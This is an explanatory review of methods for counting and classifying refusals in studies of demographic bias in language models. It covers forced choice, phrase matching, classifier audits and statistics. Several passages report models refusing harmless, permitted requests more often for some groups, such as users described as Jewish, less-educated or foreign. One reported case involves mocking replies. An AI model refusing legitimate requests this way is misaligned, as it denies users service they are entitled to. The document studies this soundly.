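Its check on whether models recognised the test shows how a list of options can create an answer. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes instead of answering an open question, they picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the mixed-quality sets and for 74% of similar sets that contained no demographic contrast.

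### Whether abstention hides a preference

The opposing view is that a model that abstains may still have a preference, which researchers will miss if they accept abstentions. Himelstein and colleagues tested ten open models with 4,800 questions that required a choice among ten groups. For example, they asked which of ten nationalities was most likely to excel as a job candidate, be a healthcare scammer or drink water. They made refusals much rarer by intervening in the models' internal processing. The share of questions that Qwen-14B answered rose from 13% to 94%, and its new answers followed familiar stereotypes, such as associating Muslims with terrorism.

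To check whether their intervention had created the bias they found, Himelstein and colleagues gave BBQ to Llama 3.1 8B with and without the intervention. The bias scores barely changed. The score for physical appearance, for example, went from 15.51 to 15.13. But the refusal rate on ambiguous questions also barely changed, from 73% to 69%, so this check provides little evidence about answers that a model would otherwise have withheld.

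Their results also suggest that refusals leave less unmeasured in newer models. Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of their questions without any intervention, and two Qwen2.5 models answered 86%. These rates are generous because they count a question as answered if at least one of several attempts named exactly one group, but ordinary testing would still have found most of what there was to find in these models. The standard of fairness is also debatable. It requires each group to be chosen equally often, even as the most likely terrorist, whereas many people would say the only fair reply is to name nobody.

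In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) similarly conclude from tests of 30 models on more than a million prompts that abstention "conceals bias rather than resolves it". They compared answers to BBQ's ambiguous questions with answers to UnQover, a benchmark that offers a choice between two people and no "unknown" option. Models trained to follow instructions often abstained on BBQ but favored one group on UnQover. GPT-4o mini, for instance, chose women more often.

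The comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing option, because the two benchmarks also ask different questions. According to the paper's appendix, models that did choose tended to give more balanced answers on UnQover than on BBQ, which further complicates the conclusion. Several models, including Gemini and Llama 3 70B, sometimes declined even though UnQover has no option for declining. Forbidding abstention therefore does not guarantee an answer, and a study that drops these refusals still has the problem it tried to avoid.

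Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, ran a better-controlled test by asking the same questions with and without the option "Prefer not to answer", presenting the options in both orders. For ten models and five benchmarks, they measured how unevenly each model chose between the two sides, from 0% for an even split to 100% for always choosing the same side. On BBQ, the models chose the neutral option between 80.5% and 99.7% of the time.

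For gender, the option not to answer changed the gap among the remaining answers by at least five percentage points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes up and sometimes down. These results don't support the conclusion of Marcuzzi and colleagues that the gap rarely changed by more than five points. On BBQ, it shrank by at least five points for nine of the ten models, and for Qwen3.6-35B it fell from 34.2% to 5.4%. On StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, it was nearly constant. The gap among voluntary answers is therefore an unreliable guide to the gap under a forced choice. On BBQ, models also gave very few voluntary answers, and these came from the questions on which they were most willing to name someone.

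Results on RedditBias, a benchmark built from online comments, are evidence that forced answers are more than noise. Model responses sometimes included the claim that the choice was random. Random choices would land on the same option about half the time after the two options swapped places, but the models picked the same option between 61% and 91% of the time. These rates also conflict with the idea that position alone determines the answer. A forced choice can reveal a consistent preference, but researchers need to test both orders to distinguish it from a tendency to pick the first option.

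A model's probabilities can also reveal a preference that its chosen answers hide. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of text. One of these, a commercial product called Jev, abstained on 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it gave 0.64 to "can't answer", 0.36 to the judge and 0.00 to the cook. In all eleven BBQ categories, Jev's bias score was more stereotyped when calculated from its probabilities than from its chosen answers. Five other decision models had no such hidden preference. Researchers therefore have to test each model for one and can't infer it from a high abstention rate.

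### From a forced answer to behaviour in use

Even a consistent lean under a forced choice may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Rath tested this directly with a small model retrained on the output of larger ones. Retraining had caused the model to replace some "unknown" answers on BBQ's multiple-choice questions with stereotypes. Rath then asked the questions again in free text, without options. If the multiple-choice answers had exposed a general tendency, stereotypes should have been more common on the questions where the model had stopped abstaining, but the risk relative to other questions was 1.14 after one version of the retraining and 0.97 after another, and neither differed reliably from 1. These questions accounted for only 2% to 3% of the stereotyped answers in free text. The result may not extend to larger models, but most forced-choice studies assume that forced answers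 reveal a general tendency without testing it.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the apparent agreement between a model's stated values and its choices depends on where the model may answer neutrally. They asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, then gave them dilemmas in which such values conflicted. They used each task to rank 16 values and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, excluding neutral answers.

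| Neutral answers permitted in | Correlation between stated values and choices |
|---|---|
| Neither task | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Abstract questions only | Higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral replies were allowed, the models gave them to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions. Excluding those replies removed weak preferences, and the strong ones that remained matched the forced choices in the dilemmas better. When the dilemmas also allowed "it depends", many models chose it nearly every time, leaving too few other choices to produce a stable ranking. The correlation of 0.7 therefore describes how well stated values predict behaviour only when a model is forced to choose, whereas most people use models in chats where the model is free to answer "it depends".

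Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise the same concern about opinion questionnaires. Researchers who use them often assume, without checking, that the answers reflect the model and not the design of the test. Pushing a model to answer can also make its answers worse. In Pipal and colleagues' study of voters' names, prompts that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy.

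How well a forced answer predicts behaviour depends mainly on whether the model will face the same restriction in use. If an employer's software shows a model two applicants and accepts only "A" or "B", forced choice is the right test, and its side effects also occur in real hiring. Applicants can lose because they were listed second, and a slight lean that settles most close contests would produce a large disparity in who gets interviews. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note that companies already use Jev to score job candidates, with software acting on the answers. Researchers testing such a system should measure and report the effect of position instead of averaging it out, because it affects applicants.

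Other systems allow models to abstain. Rath describes a study at two hospital sites in which models filled in registry entries from medical records, choosing from a fixed list or declining if they weren't confident. They declined about 1% of the time, and seldom on the questions where they were least accurate. A forced-choice test of this system would miss the most important failure, answering when the models should decline.

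If researchers don't know how a model will be used, the best option is to ask the same questions with and without abstention allowed and report the results separately. For a chat assistant, the main result should come from the version that allows abstention, since users don't normally forbid refusals. The forced version is a useful stress test if every pair of options appears in both orders and some pairs differ in a trait unrelated to the groups, such as a hobby. If hobbies affect the forced choices as much as race does, the model is using whatever difference is available to break ties rather than showing a racial bias.

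## Sorting completions into answers and non-answers

After collecting completions, researchers have to decide which ones contain an answer. Most studies have too many to read, so a program sorts them. If the program's mistakes are concentrated in one group, they can look like bias in the model.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests about each of two groups. In each group it refuses 300 requests and gives a favourable answer to 350 of the other 700, so it treats the groups alike. But it words its refusals differently for the two groups, and the sorting program finds 95% of them for group A and only 60% for group B. The measured refusal rates are 28.5% and 18%. The missed refusals are counted as answers, and if the scoring program treats anything without a "yes" as unfavourable, the measured favourable rate is 350/715, or 49%, for A and 350/820, or 43%, for B. Researchers would wrongly conclude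 that the model refuses A more often and judges B more harshly.

Kashif and colleagues at first undercounted refusals because of a single character when they compared prompts about Americans and North Koreans. Their program searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", with straight apostrophes. In 20 refusals, all to prompts about North Koreans, Llama 3.1 had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which a computer treats as a different character, so the program missed them. On the housing and care prompts, the model refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The program found only 38 of the 58, which cut the ratio to 1.15. They fixed this by converting all apostrophes to one form before matching.

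To limit such errors, researchers can write down their categories before they look at any results, sort the completions with one or more programs, check a random sample from each group by hand, and report each group's error rates.

### Categories and borderline cases

Borderline completions are common enough to change a study's findings, and a researcher who already knows which rule produces the larger gap may be drawn towards it. Written rules with examples prevent this. For the question "Should we interview this applicant, yes or no?", they might look like this:

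| Completion | Category |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't assess job candidates." | Refusal |
| "I can't make hiring decisions, but on paper, yes." | Partial refusal, scored as "yes" |
| "It depends on the team." | Off-format answer |
| "Could you send me the full job description?" | Request for clarification |
| "The applicant has strong experience in" | Truncated |

Some rules for classifying borderline replies affect only the refusal rate. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o a thousand times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Many replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length without choosing. The refusal rate is 43.6% if these replies count as refusals and 13.7% if only short, flat refusals do. Under both rules, 30.3% of replies were "yes" and 20.7%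 were "no", because the disputed replies contained no verdict. A study that excluded every reply without a verdict would therefore find the same proportion of "yes" answers under either rule.

The rule matters more when the disputed completions give the user part of what they asked for. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sent models lawful political requests, such as help with organising a petition, and changed only the country concerned. When four Chinese-developed models received the requests in Chinese, about 22% of their replies were heavily qualified but still provided some help. The main analysis treated these as answers. A second analysis counted them as "did not help":

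| Difference in non-compliance, Chinese-language prompts | Partial help counted as an answer | Partial help counted as "did not help" |
|---|---|---|
| Request concerns China rather than another country | 18.4 points | 32.3 points |
| Request involves organising people rather than expressing an opinion | 29.9 points | 26.9 points |

The effect of naming China grew because the qualified replies were mostly to requests about China. They were split much more evenly between organising and expressing an opinion, so the effect of that distinction barely changed. The new rule also reversed which of the two effects was larger. In English, where only 2.2% of replies were qualified, the rule changed nothing.

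The figure of 32.3 is less certain than 18.4 because it depends on identifying partial help, which is hard to recognise. Liu and colleagues had two AI models label each reply as full help, partial help or a refusal. In the main set of 3,436 replies, the models agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal. At least one model labelled 408 replies as partial help, but both chose that label for only five of them. The researchers had not yet resolved such disagreements for the Chinese-language replies.

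Models can also refuse more often about one group but hedge more often about another. In Kashif and colleagues' prompts about having someone as a neighbour or co-worker, Llama refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. It gave a disclaimer and then answered another 7 requests about North Koreans and 18 about Americans. Counting these replies as refusals raises the totals to 50 and 38 and lowers the ratio from 2.15 to 1.32. Across all three models in the study, it nearly eliminates the gap, with rates of 28% for North Koreans and 27% for Americans. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for such replies, which would let readers see both results.

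Requests for clarification need a rule too. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías asked Gemma 3 12B for a one-sentence response to sentence fragments such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", after telling it the user's race or nationality. The model often asked for the full prompt instead. They coded such replies as "soft refusals" and explicit statements that the model would not or could not answer as "hard refusals". Each profile received 2,201 prompts:

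| Stated identity of the user | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |

If only hard refusals are counted, the White user was refused most often, although the numbers are very small. Haq and Saldías argue that a real need for more context would not depend on the user's race, since the fragments were the same for everyone. The replies asking for context lack the requested sentence, so they are non-answers, and the difference between users is evidence of unequal service.

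Calling these clarification requests refusals is harder to defend. Asking for missing information can be the right response, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) includes incomplete and ambiguous prompts among those that a model should not simply comply with. A fragment that stops mid-sentence looks incomplete. Haq and Saldías attribute the extra questions to safety training, but a reply such as "please provide the full prompt" doesn't show that. A separate category for clarification requests would record the unequal service without assuming its cause.

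### Phrase patterns, length limits and answer parsers

The easiest way to find refusals is to search for typical phrases. The results depend on which phrases are on the list and where in the text the program looks for them. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, counts a completion as a refusal if it contains any listed phrase anywhere, and its list includes "sorry", "it is not" and "it's important to". A reply such as "Yes, though it's important to check her references" would count as a refusal.

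Matching only at the start of a completion avoids this error. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which tests whether models refuse more often when told to adopt certain identities, takes this approach. But its list of refusal phrases includes "no," and "no.", and a valid answer to a yes-or-no question might also begin with either.

Kashif and colleagues checked by hand the completions that their program had flagged as refusals. In the neighbour and co-worker prompts, it flagged 67 completions, 54 of them because of a phrase at the very start, and all 54 were refusals. Of the 13 with the phrase further in, nine were refusals and four were substantive answers of 495 to 1,353 characters. Matching only at the start would have removed all four false positives but missed nine of the 63 real refusals. All four false positives were replies to prompts about North Koreans. Two came from Llama, and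 counting them as refusals raised its refusal ratio from 2.15 to 2.25. Without the check, the study would also have discarded four real answers about North Koreans, the group that already had fewer.

A sorting program's precision is the share of the completions it flags that are non-answers, and its recall is the share of all non-answers that it flags. A phrase list can have high precision but poor recall. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a list of 31 phrases against human labels for 200 replies from 32 models. The list had a precision of 93.0% but missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because those refusals were worded indirectly.

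Other lists find too many refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of requests from cybersecurity defenders, compared a set of patterns with three human readers on 200 replies. The patterns agreed with the majority of readers on 80% of the replies and found more refusals than the readers did. The researchers treat their refusal rates as upper bounds and consider the overall trends sound. That is reasonable if the errors are spread evenly across the conditions they compare, but an overall agreement rate can't show whether they are.

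Text patterns used to sort replies can fail because of differences in punctuation, which are easy to overlook. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found eight different characters serving as apostrophes in models' writing. In Himmelreich's data, curly apostrophes would have made the patterns fail on 134 replies from o3 and none from GPT-4o, so uncorrected patterns would have distorted a comparison between the models.

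A length limit is meant to catch short refusals that contain none of the listed phrases. Kashif and colleagues flagged any completion under 50 characters, but the limit caught nothing that the phrase list had missed. A limit is also risky in a study that asks for short answers, because it can exclude valid ones such as "Yes". It is better to read very short completions than to exclude them automatically.

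An answer parser searches a completion for a permitted answer rather than for a refusal. This suits questions with a fixed set of answers, because the parser can keep a completion that apologises and then answers. Himmelreich's parser looked for "yes" or "no" in the first sentence, then in the last, then in the whole text. It ignored phrases such as "no easy answer" and recorded no clear answer if both words appeared. Simpler parsers can record refusals as decisions. One that takes the first "yes" or "no" it finds, as Gao and colleagues' did, would count "There is no way for me to judge this applicant" as a rejection. If a model refuses to answer about one group more often, such a parser will make the model appear to reject that group more often.

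### Models as classifiers

A language model can detect refusals that contain none of the usual phrases, whether it is a classifier trained for the task or a general model given written instructions. On the 200 replies in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a trained classifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the two human annotators agreed with each other. The classifier's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the annotators and 0.54 for the phrase list. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on generic data may miss refusals in a particular application.

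When a general-purpose model sorts the completions, its instructions affect which ones count as refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to edit or draft social media posts and removed refusals before analysis. It used Llama 3.1 70B to find them because this worked better than phrase matching. The prompt included a warning that a post can moralise, or argue against engaging with another post, without being a refusal. The study asked Llama about each text twice and removed the text if either reply was "yes". This catches more refusals than asking once, but it also removes more valid texts. If Llama wrongly replies "yes" to a valid text 5% of the time and the two replies are independent, almost 10% of valid texts will be removed.

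Khorramrouz and Levy combined phrase matching with classification by language models. They collected each model's most frequent replies, confirmed by hand which were refusals, and filtered out every completion that contained one of those refusals. This identified about 72% of responses as full refusals. The tested models then sorted the rest into compliance, partial refusal and refusal, and did so better when prompted to explain their reasoning. Because each model sorted its own replies, differences between models may partly reflect differences in how they classify.

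Researchers should use a classifier to detect whether a completion contains an answer, not to rate its quality, because models rate some refusals more favourably than people do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used data from Chatbot Arena, where users see two models' replies to their prompt and vote for the better one. Replies that declined on ethical grounds won 8% of the users' votes, but they won 31% when GPT-4o judged the same pairs and 27% when Llama 3 70B did.

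Part of this difference arises because the model judges declared fewer ties than users did, so ordinary replies also won more often. The ratio of wins to losses leaves out ties, and it was still 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama, compared with 0.16 for users. For technical refusals, such as a statement that the model lacks real-time data, the ratios were much closer: 0.45 for GPT-4o, 0.37 for Llama and 0.35 for users.

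A bias study that leaves refusals in and has a model grade every completion may rate the more-refused group's treatment as better than its members would. Pasch's result doesn't show that models fail to recognise refusals, because the judges were comparing the quality of replies. It also doesn't show that the users were right, since people may well vote against a model that declined their harmful request.

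### Languages that need their own patterns

A list of English refusal phrases will not catch refusals in other languages. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), refusals in Chinese, German and Russian typically open with the word for "I", and those in Japanese and Korean with a polite apology. A translated English list may miss the phrases that models use in each language.

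Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, built lists of French and German refusal phrases from the models' replies, had native speakers refine them, and used a language model as a second way to detect refusals. They tested the models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, with and without a sentence in which the user claimed to work for a national supreme court. For prompts about violence, adding the sentence raised the refusal rate of Apertus, a small open model, from 2% to 32% in French but only from 1% to 2% in German.

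A German list that missed most refusals would have produced the same pattern, and checking only the flagged completions would not have revealed the misses. Kucherenko and colleagues therefore read German completions from Apertus that neither detector had flagged and confirmed that they were real answers.

### Checking a sample by hand

The audit in *Dialect vs Demographics* is a good model for checking a refusal filter by hand. Haq and Saldías grouped the replies by model, topic and whether their phrase list had flagged them as refusals, then drew 42 at random from each group. One of the two models had no flagged replies, so the sample contained 168 flagged and 336 unflagged replies. Two reviewers independently labelled all 504 under written rules, seeing only the prompt and the reply, not the quality scores. Neither found a reply that had been wrongly flagged. One found two refusals that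 the list had missed and the other found three, so the list's recall averaged 98.5%.

This recall applies to the sample, where a third of the replies were flagged. In the full data for Gemma, the list flagged 1,743 of 13,206 replies. If all the missed refusals were Gemma's, they made up 1.2% to 1.8% of its unflagged replies in the sample. If the same rate holds for the 11,463 unflagged replies in the full data, ignoring differences between topics, the list missed roughly 140 to 200 refusals there and had a recall of 90% to 93%.

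The audit also did not sample by the user's identity, although the study compared identities. If about 170 missed refusals had all been replies to the White user, that user's refusal count would have been about 625 instead of 455, almost the same as the Black user's 637. This is unlikely, but ruling it out would require error rates for each identity.

Researchers should therefore draw separate samples of flagged and unflagged completions within each group, and scale the results up:

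estimated non-answers = flagged completions × precision + unflagged completions × share of non-answers in the unflagged sample

In the invented example at the start of this section, the program flagged 180 completions for group B as refusals, all correctly, and left 820 unflagged. Checking a random sample of 200 of the 820 would turn up about 29 refusals. The estimated total number of refusals is 180 + 820 × 29/200, or about 299, close to the true 300. The estimated recall is 180/299, or 60%. Reporting it beside the 95% for group A would show readers that the measured gap in refusals came from the sorting.

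The unflagged sample needs to be large, because missed refusals are usually rare. If a reviewer reads 300 unflagged completions and finds no refusals, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or 100 missed refusals among 10,000 unflagged completions. Kashif and colleagues did not draw such a sample, so their recall is unknown, although a search of the unflagged completions for other refusal wording found none.

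Coders should not know which group a completion concerns. Kashif and colleagues hid the model and the matched phrase from their single coder, but the text often revealed the nationality. Replacing names and nationalities with a neutral placeholder would help hide it. At least two coders should label each completion, since their disagreements show where the written rules are unclear.

Researchers can also use the labelled sample to test the main finding. Liu and colleagues had people label 480 replies without seeing the AI labels, then recalculated the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries. By the human labels, models refused 77.3% of requests about China and 21.6% of the others, a gap of about 56 points, compared with 62 in the main analysis.

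## Comparing non-answers across groups

After sorting the completions, researchers should count each group's non-answers before excluding any. A difference between groups may itself be a bias, and excluding the non-answers may also introduce selection bias.

### Tabulating each kind of non-answer

Suppose a housing association has 100 rental applications, each in two versions that differ only in whether the applicant is in their thirties or their sixties. Researchers send every version to a model ten times, which makes 1,000 requests per age group:

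| | Thirties | Sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 830 | 830 |
| Refusals | 100 | 150 |
| Off-format answers | 60 | 10 |
| Blanks and cut-off replies | 10 | 10 |

The answer rate is 83% for both groups, but the reasons for the non-answers differ. The model refused 50% more requests about older applicants than about younger ones, and it gave more off-format answers about younger applicants. If the researchers fix the prompt and every off-format answer becomes valid, the answer rates will be 89% for younger applicants and 84% for older ones.

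When the prompts about different groups aren't identical, the counts need an adjustment. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models partly on collections of existing texts, in which some groups appear more often in hateful passages than others. Suppose a model refuses 60% of hateful texts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If 70% of the texts about group A are hateful and 40% of those about group B are, its refusal rates will be 43.5% and 27%. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mix:

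adjusted rate = (refusal rate on hateful texts × overall share of hateful texts) + (refusal rate on harmless texts × overall share of harmless texts)

With an overall share of 50%, both groups in the example have an adjusted rate of 32.5%. In the real data, the adjustment changed group rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model. The adjustment can't correct for other differences between the texts, such as one group's harmless texts being more political, but paired prompts avoid this problem.

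Equal refusal rates don't rule out selection bias, because a model may refuse strong applications from one age group and weak ones from the other. Researchers who know which factors should affect the verdict, such as income or rental history, can also split the table by those factors.

### Intervals when prompts repeat

In the housing example, the refusal rates are 10% and 15%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, based on n₁ and n₂ requests, is

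(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This gives 2.1 to 7.9 points, which would seem to rule out chance if the 1,000 requests per group were independent, as the formula assumes. Ten copies of one application are not independent. In the extreme case, the model responds to all ten copies in the same way, so it always refuses 10 of the younger versions and 15 of the older ones. If it refuses both versions of eight applications, only the younger version of two and only the older version of seven, the whole difference comes from nine applications, and the interval widens to between −0.8 and 10.8 points. Chance alone would split nine applications at least as unevenly as seven to two about 18% of the time.

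Researchers can get a suitable confidence interval by resampling whole prompts, a method called the cluster bootstrap. They draw 100 applications at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each application drawn, they keep all the completions for both age versions, and they then recalculate the difference. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Keeping the two versions together matters because an application that triggers a refusal for one age often does so for the other. With only a dozen prompts, the interval is unreliable and usually too narrow, and the remedy is to write more prompts rather than resend the same ones.

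How much a repeat adds depends on the correlation ρ between completions of the same prompt. If N completions consist of m repeats of each prompt, they carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent completions. With no correlation, every completion counts in full. With perfect correlation, ten repeats are worth one.

*Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to estimate ρ for one model. The study asked six models to complete a questionnaire on abortion stigma as each of 627 invented women, and repeated this three times. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused, for 52, 64 and 55 personas in the three runs (8.3% to 10.2%). It refused at least once for 107 personas and all three times for 17. If the refusals had fallen at random in each run, it would have refused at least once for about 156 personas and all three times for probably no more than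 one. These counts give a correlation, ρ, of about 0.42, so the model's 1,881 completions are equivalent to roughly 1,020 independent ones.

Other models may be more or less consistent. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers sent each request to alter a photograph five times. Gemini mostly refused the same requests each time, while GPT's refusals varied more. A correlation estimated for one model therefore shouldn't be applied to another.

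Sharma and colleagues also counted refusals by race. The intervals below follow from their counts:

| Race or ethnicity in the prompt | Personas | Refused at least once | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 246 | 20 | 8.1% | 5% to 12% |
| Hispanic | 122 | 16 | 13.1% | 8% to 20% |
| Black | 187 | 33 | 17.6% | 13% to 24% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 32 | 8 | 25.0% | 13% to 42% |
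| Other | 40 | 30 | 75.0% | 60% to 86% |

These shares count a persona if the model refused it in any of the three runs. Counting each persona once avoids treating repeats as independent, but it makes the shares higher than the rate in a single run, and they would keep rising with more runs. The difference between Black and White personas is 9.5 points, with an interval of about 3 to 16. The share for "Other" is based on only 40 personas but is far above the rest. Its cause is less clear because the prompt template reads "You are a {race} woman", so these personas may have begun with the ungrammatical phrase "You are a Other woman", which could itself have affected the model.

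The personas also differed in age, education and religion, and these differences overlap. The model refused 60.0% of personas aged 15 to 18 at least once, compared with 6.6% of those aged 19 to 24, and some refusals included the explanation that the prompt involved a minor. It also refused 61.2% of personas who had not finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college education. But at least 28 of the 35 teenagers had no education beyond high school, so age may explain part of the education gap. A regression on all the attributes would help separate their effects.

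Comparing many groups also raises the risk of finding differences that are due to chance. If a model treats 20 pairs of groups identically, about one pair will still show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Picking out the groups with the highest and lowest refusal rates after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap between them. Researchers can guard against both problems by naming the main comparisons in advance, or by checking whether the same groups stand out in a second set of prompts.

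### Why pooling models can mislead

Averages over several models can hide a large difference in one of them. Across all six models in Sharma and colleagues' study, only 1.5% of completions were refusals, few enough that many researchers would exclude them without examining them. Pooling the models also shrinks the gap between "Other" and White personas, from 67 percentage points in one model to 11 across all six.

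Pooling can also make one model's behaviour look like a general one. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions to three models, with and without a short biography of the user. They compared how often each model refused:

| Model | No biography | Less-educated, non-native English speaker |
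|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |
| Average | 1.9% | about 4.3% |

Claude refused such users more than twice as often as users with no biography, while the other two models refused them slightly less often. The average refusal rate for such users was also more than twice as high, but only because of Claude.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) asked six models questions about computer-generated pictures of people from five ethnic groups. Four of the models refused at most 2.2% of requests about any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people. The average refusal rate for Asian people across the six models is about 20%, which is far from the rate of any individual model.

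Each group had 1,000 replies per model, but these came from only ten pictures and ten questions, so the differences within the two models are less certain than they would be with 1,000 independent replies. If Qwen2-VL gave the same result each time it saw the same picture and question, the interval for its 15.4-point difference would run from about 2 to 29 points. The pictures also showed different people in different settings, so the difference may not be due to ethnicity alone. However, the differences persisted when the researchers switched to real photographs.

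*Clash of Languages* provides a larger example, with political positions in place of groups of people. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write texts for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each combination of model, language and topic, they sent ten different prompts per side instead of repeating one. They searched the roughly 74,000 texts for refusal phrases in each language and confirmed 790 refusals by hand. Models declined to argue against a position ("con") 2.86 times as often as they declined to argue for it ("pro"):

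| Model | Con requests refused | Pro requests refused | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 256 (11.4%) | 107 (4.8%) | 6.7 points | 2.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 107 (4.8%) | 61 (2.7%) | 2.1 points | 1.8 |
| Qwen-Plus | 90 (4.0%) | 7 (0.3%) | 3.7 points | 12.9 |
| Other eight models | 101 (0.6%) | 19 (0.1%) | 0.5 points | 5.3 |
| All eleven | 554 (2.2%) | 194 (0.8%) | 1.5 points | 2.9 |

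The pooled results show more refusals on the con side, and so do the results for every model that refused more than once. But pooling hid how much the models differed in how often they refused. GPT-5.4 mini, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen-Plus produced 84% of the refusals, and two models never refused.

Researchers should report the difference as well as the ratio. In the table, Qwen-Plus has by far the largest ratio because it almost never refused to argue for a position. But GPT-5.4 mini has the largest difference, so exclusion would make its two sets of texts the most unequal in size.

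Even rare refusals can affect much of a dataset. About 1% of the texts were refusals, but they occurred in 335 of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic. Dropping every combination with a refusal would remove 13.6% of the combinations. Dropping a language and topic for all models if any model refused would remove 71%.

### When a refusal protects a group and when it denies a service

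A difference in refusal rates can favour either group, depending on what the user asked for. Refusing to write an insulting essay about Mexicans protects Mexicans, while refusing to help a Mexican user with a tax form denies that user a service.

Khorramrouz and Levy used refusal rates to measure how well models protect different groups. They put 41 groups into 800 templates for harmful requests and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Refusal rates for requests about Mexicans were among the three highest of the 21 nationalities in every model, while those for Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently among the lowest. Among religious groups, the rates were highest for Jews and Muslims and lowest for Taoists. Averaged over the models, requests about transgender people were refused more often than requests about men or women. The models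 therefore tended to protect marginalised groups better and were more willing to write hateful text about groups such as Americans and heterosexuals.

They also tested 24 combinations of groups. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for the nationality or religion alone. Refusal rates for single groups therefore don't reliably predict how a model treats people who belong to two.

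Khorramrouz and Levy's rates for full refusals are more reliable than their split between partial refusal and compliance. Their classification had a combined precision and recall score of 98.4% for refusals but only about 55% for the other two categories. They also ran each prompt only once and tested for differences with a chi-square test, which does not account for every group receiving the same templates. A test that compares the groups template by template can usually detect smaller differences. Their one exception, that GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders (p = 0.087), is therefore weak evidence that it treats them alike.

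Al Hasan and Biswas measured both protection and service in 21 models. A model's rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with its rate of complying with harmful ones, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people, its two highest rates for any group. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish.

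These extra refusals did not come with better protection for the group most affected by them. Llama 3.1 8B produced unsafe text in response to 0.19% of toxic prompts about Jewish people, compared with 0.04% for Muslims, though both rates are tiny. Other models protected some groups much less. Airavata, a small model developed for India, complied with 8.99% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in any of the models.

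Chehbouni and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, an early work on refusals as a denial of service. They argued that safeguards against offensive text can make a model less helpful to the groups they are meant to protect, and gave the hypothetical example of a bank's chatbot that refuses to deal with a client called Mohammed. The same year, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that Claude declined to answer some less-educated users from Iran or Russia on topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. When it refused less-educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 43.74% of the time.

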